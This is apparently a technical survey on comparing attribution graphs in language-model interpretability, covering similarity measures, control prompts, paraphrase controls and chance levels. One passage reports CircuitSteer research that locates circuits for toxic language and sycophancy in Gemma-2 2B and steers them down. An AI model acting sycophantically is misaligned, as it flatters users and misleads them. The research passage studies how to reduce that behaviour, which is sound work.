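A similarity score for two graphs needs a rule for which nodes correspond. The strictest rule matches two nodes only if they have the same feature at the same token position. Rewording the Dallas prompt as a question moves every shared word two places later, so under this rule the graphs for the two versions would share almost no nodes, even if the model processed both in the same way.

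### Matching the nodes

The simplest solution is to ignore position and merge all nodes that have the same feature. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, released software that does this to combine results from several phrasings of one fact. For each phrasing, it adds up a feature's scores over all positions and divides by the median score for that phrasing. It then takes a power mean over the m phrasings,

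((1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Φ(p) is the feature's score on phrasing p. Setting ρ to ½ favours features that recur across phrasings, and setting it to 2 favours features that stand out on one. A feature with scores of 4 and 0 gets 1 with the first setting and 2.83 with the second, while a feature with scores of 2 and 2 gets 2 either way. Friedman and Song did not evaluate this tool.

Merging nodes by feature discards the positions where the feature was active. In indirect object identification, it would combine a "John" feature at the first mention of John with the same feature at the second, although the task depends on detecting that the name is repeated.

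Adding scores across positions can also distort them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. Scores of 100 and −100 at two positions add up to 0, so an important edge disappears from the ranking. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, allowing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Using absolute values prevents cancellation, but an edge with small effects at many positions can still outrank one with a large effect at a single position. This second problem changed a similar share of the top edges.

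Haklay and colleagues instead match spans of tokens. They divide every prompt into labelled spans that come in the same order, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject. The score for an edge between two spans is the sum over all edges between their tokens, averaged over prompts. This keeps the position of each span but discards differences within it, so the choice of boundaries affects the result. For the task of completing a later year, a language model wrote one set of spans that kept all four digits of the starting year together. Small circuits found with these spans were less faithful than those found with spans that separated the last two digits. The fixed order also limits which prompts can be compared. "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" can't use the same spans as the original prompt because it puts the city before the word "capital".

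Neither method helps when the model uses different features for the same role, as with the twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Ameisen and colleagues group such features into supernodes. On their acronym prompt, three features respond to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word beginning with D. If a rewording activates a different one of the three, comparing the graphs by supernode correctly shows no change.

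Grouping discards every difference within a group, and Ameisen and colleagues think that grouping by hand probably loses information. Grouping by hand also gives the researcher a lot of control over the result. Groups as broad as "place", "relation" and "answer" would make the Dallas and Oakland graphs identical, along with the graphs for many other factual questions. Researchers therefore need to fix the groups before the comparison, preferably with a rule that doesn't use the graphs being compared. The *Circuit-Diff* software includes such a rule as an option, adapted from Birardi and Paulo. It assigns each feature a role based on the feature's activity on a fixed set of probe prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a stricter rule, counting a feature as common to two graphs only if it falls in the same supernode in both.

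### Comparing sets

Once the nodes match, the simplest comparison is between the set of features in one graph, A, and the set in the other, B. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one graph has 100 features, the other has 80, and they share 60. Together they contain 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 different features, so J is 0.5. If all 80 features of the smaller graph were also in the larger one, J would still be only 80/100 = 0.8. The index therefore mixes a difference in content with a difference in size. Containment removes the effect of size:

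C = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

Containment here is 60/80 = 0.75. But a very small graph can easily have high containment. A graph of three features that are active on nearly every prompt would have a containment of 1 in almost any other graph, so it is best to report both scores and the sizes of the two sets.

The same formulas work for edges, but the values are usually lower because two graphs can share an edge only if they share the nodes at both ends. Suppose two graphs have ten nodes each, with an edge between every pair of nodes, and share eight nodes. The Jaccard index for nodes is 8/12, or 0.67. Each graph has 45 edges and they share at most 28, so the index for edges is at most 28/62, or 0.45.

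### Comparing weights

Set measures give a feature with almost no influence the same weight as the most important one. To take importance into account, a researcher can divide each feature's influence on the output by the total for its graph, so that the shares add up to 1. If feature i has share p_i in one graph and q_i in the other, the influence-weighted overlap is

O = Σ min(p_i, q_i).

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for graphs with no features in common. Cosine similarity uses products instead:

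cos = Σ p_i q_i / (√Σ p_i² × √Σ q_i²).

A few large features dominate cosine similarity. It also works for signed quantities such as edge weights, so it can reveal a feature that promotes the answer on one prompt and suppresses it on the other, which a comparison of influence would miss.

Rank-biased overlap uses only the order of the features. If n_d is the number of features that appear in the top d of both rankings, then

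RBO = (1 − r) Σ_d r^(d−1) × n_d/d,

where d runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and r, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls down the list. With r = 0.9, swapping the top two features lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, but swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.995.

Some evidence supports giving the top of the ranking this extra weight. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two fast methods of ranking edges with a slow one that replaces each edge's activity in turn. Over all edges, ordinary edge attribution patching agreed better with the slow ranking than the version that averages gradients along a path did. But the averaging version generally agreed better on the top 50 edges, and its circuits were more faithful on several tasks.

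The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from their average, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i).

It ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common.

An invented example shows how much all these measures depend on the matching. Suppose that in the graph for the original Dallas prompt, a Texas feature has 0.5 of the influence, a "say a capital" feature 0.3, and a "say Austin" feature 0.2. The graph for the question is the same, except that the last 0.2 belongs to a near-duplicate "say Austin" feature that is active in questions. Each "say Austin" feature has an average share of 0.1 across the two graphs, so each adds ½ × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.1 bits to the divergence.

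| Measure | Separate features | "Say Austin" features grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.5 | 1 |
| Influence-weighted overlap | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.2 bits | 0 bits |

No formula can establish that the two features are duplicates. The last row is also easy to get wrong, because some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.45 here.

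### How settings and text change the scores

Two papers on other uses of these graphs, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), set the edge-pruning threshold at 95% instead of the usual 98%. This difference alone would affect the edge overlap between graphs from different papers.

The node threshold can have a much larger effect. The acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned at several thresholds has 236 nodes at 95% and 55 at 80%. The smaller set should lie inside the larger one, so containment is 1, but the Jaccard index is only 55/236, or 0.23, for two versions of the same graph. Calculating the weighted measures on the full graphs before pruning can avoid this problem. If only pruned graphs are available, repeating the comparison at several thresholds will show whether the result depends on the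 threshold.

Longer prompts produce more nodes. At about 235 active features per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an eight-token prompt has roughly 1,880 feature nodes before pruning, and a ten-token prompt has roughly 2,350. Even if every node in the shorter prompt's graph had a match in the longer one's, the Jaccard index would be only 0.8. Pruning doesn't reliably correct for this, since the amount it removes also depends on prompt length.

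Extra words affect the weighted measures too. Suppose two added words account for a tenth of the total influence, and the original features split the rest in the same proportions as before. The influence-weighted overlap falls to 0.9 and the divergence rises to 0.05 bits. If the extra influence is spread thinly over many features, the cosine stays close to 1. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing only the parts that the prompts share, as long as they also report how much influence comes from the other parts.

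Error nodes are harder to deal with. Suppose they hold 0.2 of the influence in one graph and 0.5 in the other because the transcoder reconstructs an unusual wording badly, while the named features keep the same proportions among themselves. If all errors count as one item, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the divergence is 0.07 bits. Leaving out the errors and rescaling the features gives a perfect score, even though half of the second graph's influence is unexplained. Matching error nodes by layer and position is worse, because two errors at the same place can contain completely different activity and still count as shared. The fairest solution is to compare the features separately and report each graph's share of errors next to the result.

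A relative cut-off creates another kind of artificial difference. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compares graphs for altered versions of a prompt and labels the quarter of nodes whose activation varies least "core" and the quarter whose activation varies most "variant". This can show which nodes are most sensitive, but not whether any are sensitive, because a quarter of the nodes would be labelled "variant" even if every change were tiny.

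### The same prompt in an edited model

In their main experiments, Friedman and Song avoided the alignment problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing the model. They edited the weights of Gemma-2 2B to replace one fact, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then drew graphs for the model before and after the edit, using the same transcoder for both, and counted the nodes that appeared or disappeared.

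Across 500 such edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the later graphs were new, but only 27.2% of the nodes in the earlier graphs had disappeared. If both figures held for a single pair of graphs, the later graph would be about 13 times as large as the earlier one, containment would be 0.73, and the Jaccard index would be about 0.05. Many of the new nodes may be extra features that a transcoder trained on the original model produces in response to the edited model's unfamiliar activity. This is more likely than one changed fact replacing nearly all of the computation. The coverage scores support this explanation. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06, while neither changed much on prompts about other facts.

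To get a usable list, Friedman and Song kept only the nodes whose activation changed by more than the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about related but unedited facts. This left 14.0% of the gained nodes and 3.2% of the lost nodes.

They also tested whether the changed nodes mattered. In the original model, they amplified the top 5% of the nodes that had appeared, to see whether this would promote the new answer as the edit had. Across 24 edits, this raised the new answer's centred logit (its logit minus the average over all tokens) by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for amplifying the same number of the most influential nodes. Suppressing nodes that had disappeared lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for suppressing the most influential nodes. After they applied the 99th-percentile cut-off, choosing which nodes to suppress by their influence worked better. The difference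 between the graphs therefore helped to find what the edit had added, but the original graph was as good or better for finding what the edit had removed.

One score used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each node's outgoing edges before and after the edit. The features it selected had no more effect than random ones. One reason may be that each node's edges are scaled to sum to 1 before the comparison, so a node with negligible output can score as high as an important one.

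Another of their checks, which looks for features that recur across unrelated edits, would be useful for comparing wordings. One feature was among the top changes in 12 of 25 edits to unrelated facts. It was active in the layers that the editing method modifies, so it probably reflects the method rather than any particular fact. Similarly, a feature for question marks could appear in every comparison between a statement and a question, whatever the topic.

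### Overlap and function

Two circuits can differ in many of their parts and still do the same thing. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits for behaviours such as toxic language and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The circuits' features come from sparse autoencoders, dictionaries trained to reproduce a model's activity at one layer. An edge joins two features in successive analysed layers if they are active together and write in similar directions, so the circuits are not attribution graphs. At each layer, the method averages the directions of the circuit's features into a vector. Adding a multiple of that vector to the residual stream makes the behaviour less likely.

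Saadatinia and colleagues drew the example prompts for Gemma-2 2B twice, with different random seeds, and compared the resulting circuits. The Jaccard index for edges was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors agreed much better, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.97, and had nearly the same effect on behaviour. This gap makes sense because replacing one feature with another that points in a similar direction counts as a complete mismatch in the Jaccard index but barely changes the averaged steering vector. The method also selects features whose directions are similar, which accounts for part of the agreement between the vectors.

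They then kept the prompts that show the behaviour and changed the contrasting prompts. The reduction in the table is the fall in the average probability of the behaviour.

| Behaviour and contrasting prompts | Edge Jaccard with original | Vector cosine with original | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity, general web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy, original | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
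| Sycophancy, new draw of similar prompts | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy, both sets drawn again | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |
| Sycophancy, Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |

Two of the sycophancy circuits had almost the same edge overlap with the original, 0.20 and 0.22, but one lost four fifths of the effect and the other lost none. A toxicity circuit with an overlap of only 0.07 kept most of its effect. Cosine similarity better predicted how much of the effect remained, as one would expect, since it compares the vectors that the researchers add to the model.

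Hanna and colleagues had already tested more directly in 2024 whether circuits that overlap also function alike, using circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. For each of eight simple tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found that reached 85% faithfulness. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, assuming that circuits for the same mechanism should be able to replace each other.

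Over all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with success, at 0.87 for nodes and 0.86 for edges. Much of this correlation came from circuits with almost nothing in common, which naturally fail on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap predicted little about success. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and the circuit for naming an object's category ("diamonds, and other") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Two variants of the later-year task had a similar node overlap, 0.64, and their circuits worked well on each other's task.

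Hanna and colleagues suggest that the category circuit did better because it was much larger. A Jaccard index can't represent such a one-way relation. Dividing the number of shared nodes by each circuit's size in turn would show the asymmetry, but not which nodes matter. In their experiments, the connection from the input to the first MLP layer was often crucial. If a circuit lacked only this edge out of 1,000, it would have a Jaccard index of 0.999 with the complete circuit but might not work at all.

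One proposed measure is a weighted graph edit distance, which would add up the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, giving more weight to edits on important edges. In 2024 this was impractical for published circuits because few papers reported edge scores. Attribution graphs include edge weights, so they don't have this problem, but the distance would still only compare descriptions of the model without testing what the model does.

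### Choosing a measure for the claim

The Jaccard index and containment are suitable for testing the claim that the model uses the same parts for two wordings, after merging nodes by feature or matching spans. The result should hold at several pruning thresholds. Grouping features is appropriate only if the claim is about kinds of features, such as "some feature for Texas", rather than particular ones.

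Testing whether parts have the same importance in both graphs requires a weighted measure. Influence-weighted overlap is the easiest to interpret because a value of 0.8 means that the two distributions share 80% of the influence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a reasonable alternative, and rank-biased overlap is useful when only the order of the leading features is reliable. Testing whether parts also promote or suppress the answer in the same way requires signed edge weights. All of these values are hard to interpret without a chance level and a ceiling for the same kind of graph.

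To establish that two graphs describe the same function, a researcher has to find a circuit on each wording and test it on the other, after matching the token positions. No overlap score can establish this. For the Dallas prompts, the researcher keeps the parts found on the statement, ablates everything else while the model answers the question, and checks whether the model still prefers "Austin" by about the same margin. The researcher then runs the reverse test with the parts found on the question. To test a narrower claim about one step, the researcher needs only to make the same intervention on both wordings.

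## Control prompts that separate wording from computation

Suppose the graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts have an influence-weighted overlap of 0.6. The missing 0.4 could come from the facts the model retrieved, the changed word in the prompt, or both. To separate these causes, a researcher needs at least four prompts that vary wording and computation independently.

| | Same computation | Different computation |
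|---|---|---|
| Same wording | the capital of the state containing Dallas is | the capital of the state containing Oakland is |
| Different wording | What is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | What is the capital of the state containing Oakland? |

The labels are approximate. Asking about Oakland requires changing at least one word, so "same wording" means that the prompts differ by the smallest edit that changes the task. "Different computation" means only that the model retrieves different facts, because it seems to use the same two-step procedure for both cities.

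Running the Dallas statement twice shows how much the result varies when nothing changes. Comparing it with the Dallas question shows the effect of wording alone, and comparing it with the Oakland statement shows the effect of new facts in nearly the same wording. The Oakland question shows whether changing the city has the same effect in both wordings.

A researcher who compares the Dallas statement only with the Oakland statement can't rule out that any one-word edit would have changed the graph as much. If the researcher compares it only with the Dallas question, they can't tell whether an overlap of 0.6 is low, because they don't know how far the overlap falls when the model does something different.

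*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) concludes that comparing meaning-changing edits with a matched superficial edit doesn't isolate meaning from surface form. The meaning-changing edits altered the geometry of the model's late layers more than the superficial edit did, which would normally suggest that the geometry tracks meaning. But rewordings that kept the meaning also altered the geometry strongly, sometimes more than the meaning-changing edits did.

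The Oakland question affects how a researcher interprets individual features, though it is easy to leave out. The table gives invented influence shares for three features.

| Feature | Dallas statement | Oakland statement | Dallas question | Oakland question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Question mark | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unlabelled | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The Texas feature depends on the city, and the question-mark feature depends on the wording. The unlabelled feature is active only when the prompt is a question about Dallas. Without the Oakland question, this feature would look like another effect of wording. Its activity may instead mean that the model handles Dallas differently in a question, which the researcher could test with an intervention.

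### Matching the size of the edit

The Oakland swap changes one word, while turning the statement into a question takes three edits. If the question changes the graph more, that may be only because more of the text changed.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in counterfactual prompting. A researcher using this method changes one attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attributes any change in the output to that attribute. They argue that this inference isn't valid by itself because changing the attribute always changes the text too. A researcher can also edit the same attribute in many ways, which may have different effects.

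Their solution is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. They count the token insertions, deletions and replacements and divide by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then writes a paraphrase and gets feedback on its size, for up to 50 attempts, until it is within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt succeeds, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. For each prompt they calculate

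Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

where pᵢ is the original, pᵢ′ the version with the targeted edit, pᵢ″ the paraphrase, and d the divergence between the model's output distributions. The targeted edit has an effect of its own only if the average Δ is reliably above zero.

On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter model 14.9% of the time. Matched paraphrases changed it 14.1% of the time, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was probably sensitivity to any edit. For a 70-billion-parameter model the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

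Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical triage question 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. A large targeted edit will therefore tend to look important when compared with a light paraphrase, and a small edit will tend to look harmless when compared with a heavy one.

Yang and colleagues then retested several published effects.

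| Data set | Effect before the paraphrase control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb: triage decisions by two Llama 3.1 models | An earlier study reported effects of patients' gender and writing style | 5 of 120 tests significant, none for gender |
| Q-Pain: pain treatment decisions by GPT-2 Large | 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups significant | For 4 of the 5, paraphrasing also had a significant effect |
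| DiscrimEval: yes-or-no decisions about people by two Llama 3.1 models | Shifts of up to 1.00 in the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" | 0 of 14 demographic contrasts significant |
| Bias in Bios: professor or nurse, by two Qwen3 models | Well-documented link between gender and occupation | Effect survives: a swap to female lowers "professor" by about 0.5 logits relative to "nurse" |

All five surviving MedPerturb results were for colourful language, such as added exclamations, in the smaller model. These results may be slightly inflated because the paraphrases were often smaller than the largest edits, though half of the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target size.

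The method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the two Llama models' answers 87% and 96% of the time. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers to that question.

The null results are limited evidence, partly because the tests were small, with 100 cases for MedPerturb and 70 for DiscrimEval. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict. For Q-Pain, the significant effect of paraphrasing doesn't show that it was at least as large as the demographic effect.

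Most of the tests also compare only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose a change of race raises the logit of "yes" by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrases raise it by 1 in half the scenarios and lower it by 1 in the other half. The changes are the same size, but only the change of race produces a bias. On Bias in Bios, a test of direction showed a clear effect, even though the share of answers changed by the gender swap was less than one percentage point higher than the share changed by paraphrases. The DiscrimEval analysis did not test direction, so race may still have a consistent effect there.

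The same formula works for attribution graphs if d is a distance between graphs, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their influence shares. To match the Oakland swap, the paraphrase should change one word, for example by replacing "containing" with "including". The researcher would repeat this for many cities and test whether the average Δ is above zero. To test direction, the researcher would check whether the features for the original state weaken every time.

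For large edits, it is hard to get a paraphrase that differs enough from the original. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares models' written reasoning across languages and uses English paraphrases to measure how much the reasoning varies when the language stays the same. It instructs the paraphrasing model to overlap with the original as little as possible. Without this instruction, the model would restate the question nearly word for word, and the control would not measure the effect of rewording.

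Two edits of the same size can have different effects, however. In *AgentDiff* (2026), edits to meaning-bearing wording changed AI agents' answers 18.9 percentage points more often than edits to presentation did. After matching for edit distance, the gap was 19.7 points. A small edit can also have a large effect. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), replacing one object phrase with another changed GPT-2 small's accuracy on indirect object identification by 85 percentage points, although the object doesn't affect who receives it.

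A good control should therefore also match the kind of word changed and its position. In the Dallas example, replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" changes one city name, as the Oakland swap does, but the state is still Texas and the answer is still "Austin". If the Texas features stay active for Houston but disappear for Oakland, changing the city name is very unlikely to be the cause by itself.

Replacing Dallas with Oakland also changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which accounts for part of the difference between the graphs. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) controls for this with pairs of prompts that share an answer but need different computations, such as an addition and a multiplication that both give 9. Pairing the Dallas prompt with "The capital of Texas is" would do the same, since both lead to "Austin" but only the Dallas prompt requires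 the model to find the state.

### Repeats, fixed sentences and neutral queries

Repeating the original prompt is the weakest control. A fixed prompt gives the same next-token probabilities on every run, apart from small numerical differences, so two graphs of it should be almost identical. Repeats are more useful when a model samples its answers at random. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded this sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were not significant against the matched paraphrase. A repeat therefore can't replace a paraphrase, although the two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole gap.

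Another option is to add the same irrelevant sentence to every prompt. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" at the front of their triage questions. This takes little effort and leaves the original wording intact. In a graph, it would show how much the features on the original words change just because they come later in a longer text. But it is a poor match for large edits. Colourful language changed Llama 3.1 70B's answers about self-management at home 10 percentage points more often than the fixed sentence did, but only 2 points more often than the matched paraphrase.

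When only the final request in a prompt varies, a neutral request is a useful baseline. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, used one to find which part of a long system prompt influences an answer. Their sparse autoencoders are trained on a model's average activity over a whole turn or paragraph, so each node in the graph represents a feature of that passage, not of a single token. They wrote a twelve-paragraph system prompt of instructions for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and eight queries, each aimed at one paragraph. They measured each paragraph's share of the attribution that came from the system prompt. For the baseline graph, they kept the system prompt and asked the model to write a few sentences expressing what it wanted to say to the reader.

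| Query | Paragraph it targets | Share with neutral query | Change with targeted query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name and maker | Identity | 20.2% | +1.8 points |
| A user who feels hopeless | Crisis hotline | 6.2% | +1.0 points |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Mathematics | 6.2% | +0.8 points |
| Fish near coral reefs | Marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 points |

The mathematics paragraph's share rose more from the baseline than the marine biology paragraph's, which was already close to its final 14.1% before the query mentioned fish. Without the baseline, the marine biology paragraph would look twice as important to its query as the mathematics paragraph, at 7.0%, does to its own.

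The target paragraph's share rose for all eight queries, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, so the graphs seem to reflect something about the request. But the increases are small next to the baseline shares, which ranged from about 4% to 20%. The test also used only one neutral query, and several would give a better estimate of how much the shares vary between requests unrelated to any paragraph.

### When a paraphrase changes the computation

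A paraphrase is a control only if the model processes it the same way as the original prompt, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a list with the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked in five different wordings how often the word appears. The model answered 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8.

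Venkatesh used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. The table shows the top-ranked number before and after layer 26's MLP.

| Wording | Entering layer 26 | After its MLP | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
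| "Tally the occurrences…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Short form: "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the original wording, the MLP replaced the right number with a wrong one, but with "How many times", the same number passed through the layer unchanged. Formatting also affected the answer. When Venkatesh kept the original instruction but separated the apples with line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces, the model answered 10.

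A researcher who treated these five wordings as equivalent would use a real change in computation as the baseline for harmless variation. Venkatesh tested one small model with single prompts, so the result doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that prompts with the same meaning can produce different computations.

Matching final answers don't show that the model did the same computation for two prompts, either. The model answered correctly for both "How many times" and "Tally", but a logit lens showed that the leading number entering layer 26 was 10 for one and 8 for the other. A logit lens gives only a rough view, so this suggests but doesn't prove that the model counted in two different ways.

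### Checking paraphrases without selecting the result

Three checks are worth making before anyone compares the graphs:

- whether the model gives the same answer to both wordings;
- whether its output probabilities are similar, since "Austin" at 90% and "Austin" at 40% are the same answer but not the same behaviour;
- whether people, or a different model, judge the two prompts to have the same meaning, without seeing how the model under study responded.

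It is hard to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AUGMENT, a framework that generates specific kinds of paraphrase and checks whether each one follows the instructions, keeps the meaning and sounds natural. Human annotators assessed 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was between 0.75 and 0.92 for changes of preposition and changes to a formal style, but only about 0.2 for synonyms. For switches between active and passive voice, the annotators rejected more than half of the paraphrases that the automatic filter accepted.

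Discarding every paraphrase that changes the answer biases the comparison with targeted edits, because it removes the cases in which wording had the largest effect. Suppose a researcher tests 100 paraphrases. The average graph distance is 0.20 for the 86 that leave the answer unchanged and 0.50 for the 14 that change it, or about 0.24 over all 100. If a targeted edit also has an average distance of 0.24, it changes the graph no more than rewording does, but it would seem to have an effect of its own if it were compared with only the 86.

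Excluding paraphrases that change the meaning is safe as long as that judgement is made first and doesn't depend on the model's response. The other two checks should only be used to sort the paraphrases into groups, with results reported for each group and for all of them together. Comparing only paraphrases that leave the answer unchanged is reasonable when the claim is about such cases, for example that a model reaches "Austin" by different routes in two wordings, but the result then applies only to them.

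### Reporting kinds of paraphrase separately

Different kinds of paraphrase can have opposite effects, so their average effect can be close to zero. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models with five kinds of paraphrase: changes of preposition, synonyms, switches between active and passive voice, formal style and African American English. On BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by an average of 0.12% from the original prompts, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

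The effects also varied by topic. Switching the voice lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. With unrestricted paraphrases, the changes were −3.49% and +0.22%.

These figures probably understate some effects. When no paraphrase passed the automatic checks, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence, which can't change the model's answer. This pulls the average towards zero, especially for kinds of paraphrase that often fail the checks.

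Keeping the kinds of paraphrase separate is also useful because they are likely to affect different parts of an attribution graph. A synonym replaces the features that respond to a particular word, a switch between active and passive voice moves words to new positions, and a formal style may activate features for formal writing. An average over all the paraphrases wouldn't describe any of these changes well. If the targeted edit replaces a single word, single-word synonyms are the most relevant group.

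### Where the answer stands in the text

Format can mislead even when the wording of the relevant content stays the same. A common test of whether a model uses written reasoning is to corrupt some of the steps and measure how much accuracy falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that, for small models, such tests partly detect where the answer is written.

Garcia tested Qwen 2.5-3B with worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, most of which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. This suggests that the larger drop came mostly from corrupting the stated answer rather than the final steps of the reasoning.

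Another of Garcia's experiments uses a two-by-two design. It varies the reasoning and the answer line independently and measures how often the model answers correctly.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The models use the reasoning, although they rely on the answer line more. Wrong reasoning lowers the score by at most 5 points when the answer line is correct, as Garcia emphasises. But when the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises the score by 38 points for the smaller model and about 31 for the larger, which an experiment with only correct answer lines would not have shown.

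The effect of including an answer also depends on its position. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

The format effect was weaker in the largest model. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 17 points with the answer line and by 2 without it. Qwen 2.5-32B answered every problem correctly without the line, and corrupting the last third made no difference.

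Garcia reports a 9.3-fold reduction for Qwen 2.5-7B, but only on the 76 of 300 problems that the model got right in both formats, a subset selected by outcome. Over all 300, removing the answer line lowered accuracy from about 61% to 27% even with the reasoning intact, and corrupting the last third of the reasoning then raised accuracy by 12 points.

Even filler text can change a model's answers. When Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this. Garcia recommends that every such study test the model on the question alone, record where the answer appears, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. If the answer always appears in the same place, the study should be repeated without the answer.

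The Dallas prompts also differ in format. The statement ends in "is", so the next word should be the capital. After the question, a model may start with "The" or a line break, and a graph for that token would explain how the model begins a reply, not how it finds Austin. Adding "Answer:" to the end of all four prompts makes the capital more likely to come next. The researcher still has to check that it does, and should trace the same output token for both wordings.

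## Setting a chance level and a ceiling for graph differences

An overlap of 0.40 between two graphs can be high or low, depending on what the same procedure gives for unrelated graphs and for graphs that should be identical. The chance level is the similarity expected between two random graphs of the same sizes. The ceiling is the similarity between graphs when the researcher repeats the procedure without changing anything of interest.

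### How much random graphs overlap

Suppose one graph has 100 features and another has 80, both drawn at random from the same 1,000 candidates. Each of the 80 features has a 1 in 10 chance of being among the 100, so the graphs share 8 features on average. With 8 shared features, the two graphs contain 172 different features in total, so the Jaccard index is 8/172, or about 0.05. Containment is 8/80, or 0.10.

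The number of shared features varies from draw to draw and follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Its standard deviation here is about 2.6, so 16 shared features would be three standard deviations above chance, although the Jaccard index would still be only 0.10. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this distribution to test whether two sets of ten attention heads overlap by accident. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, two such sets share 0.7 heads on average, and only about 1 in 500 random draws would share four or more. Four shared heads give a Jaccard index of only 0.25, so a very small p-value doesn't mean that two circuits are mostly the same.

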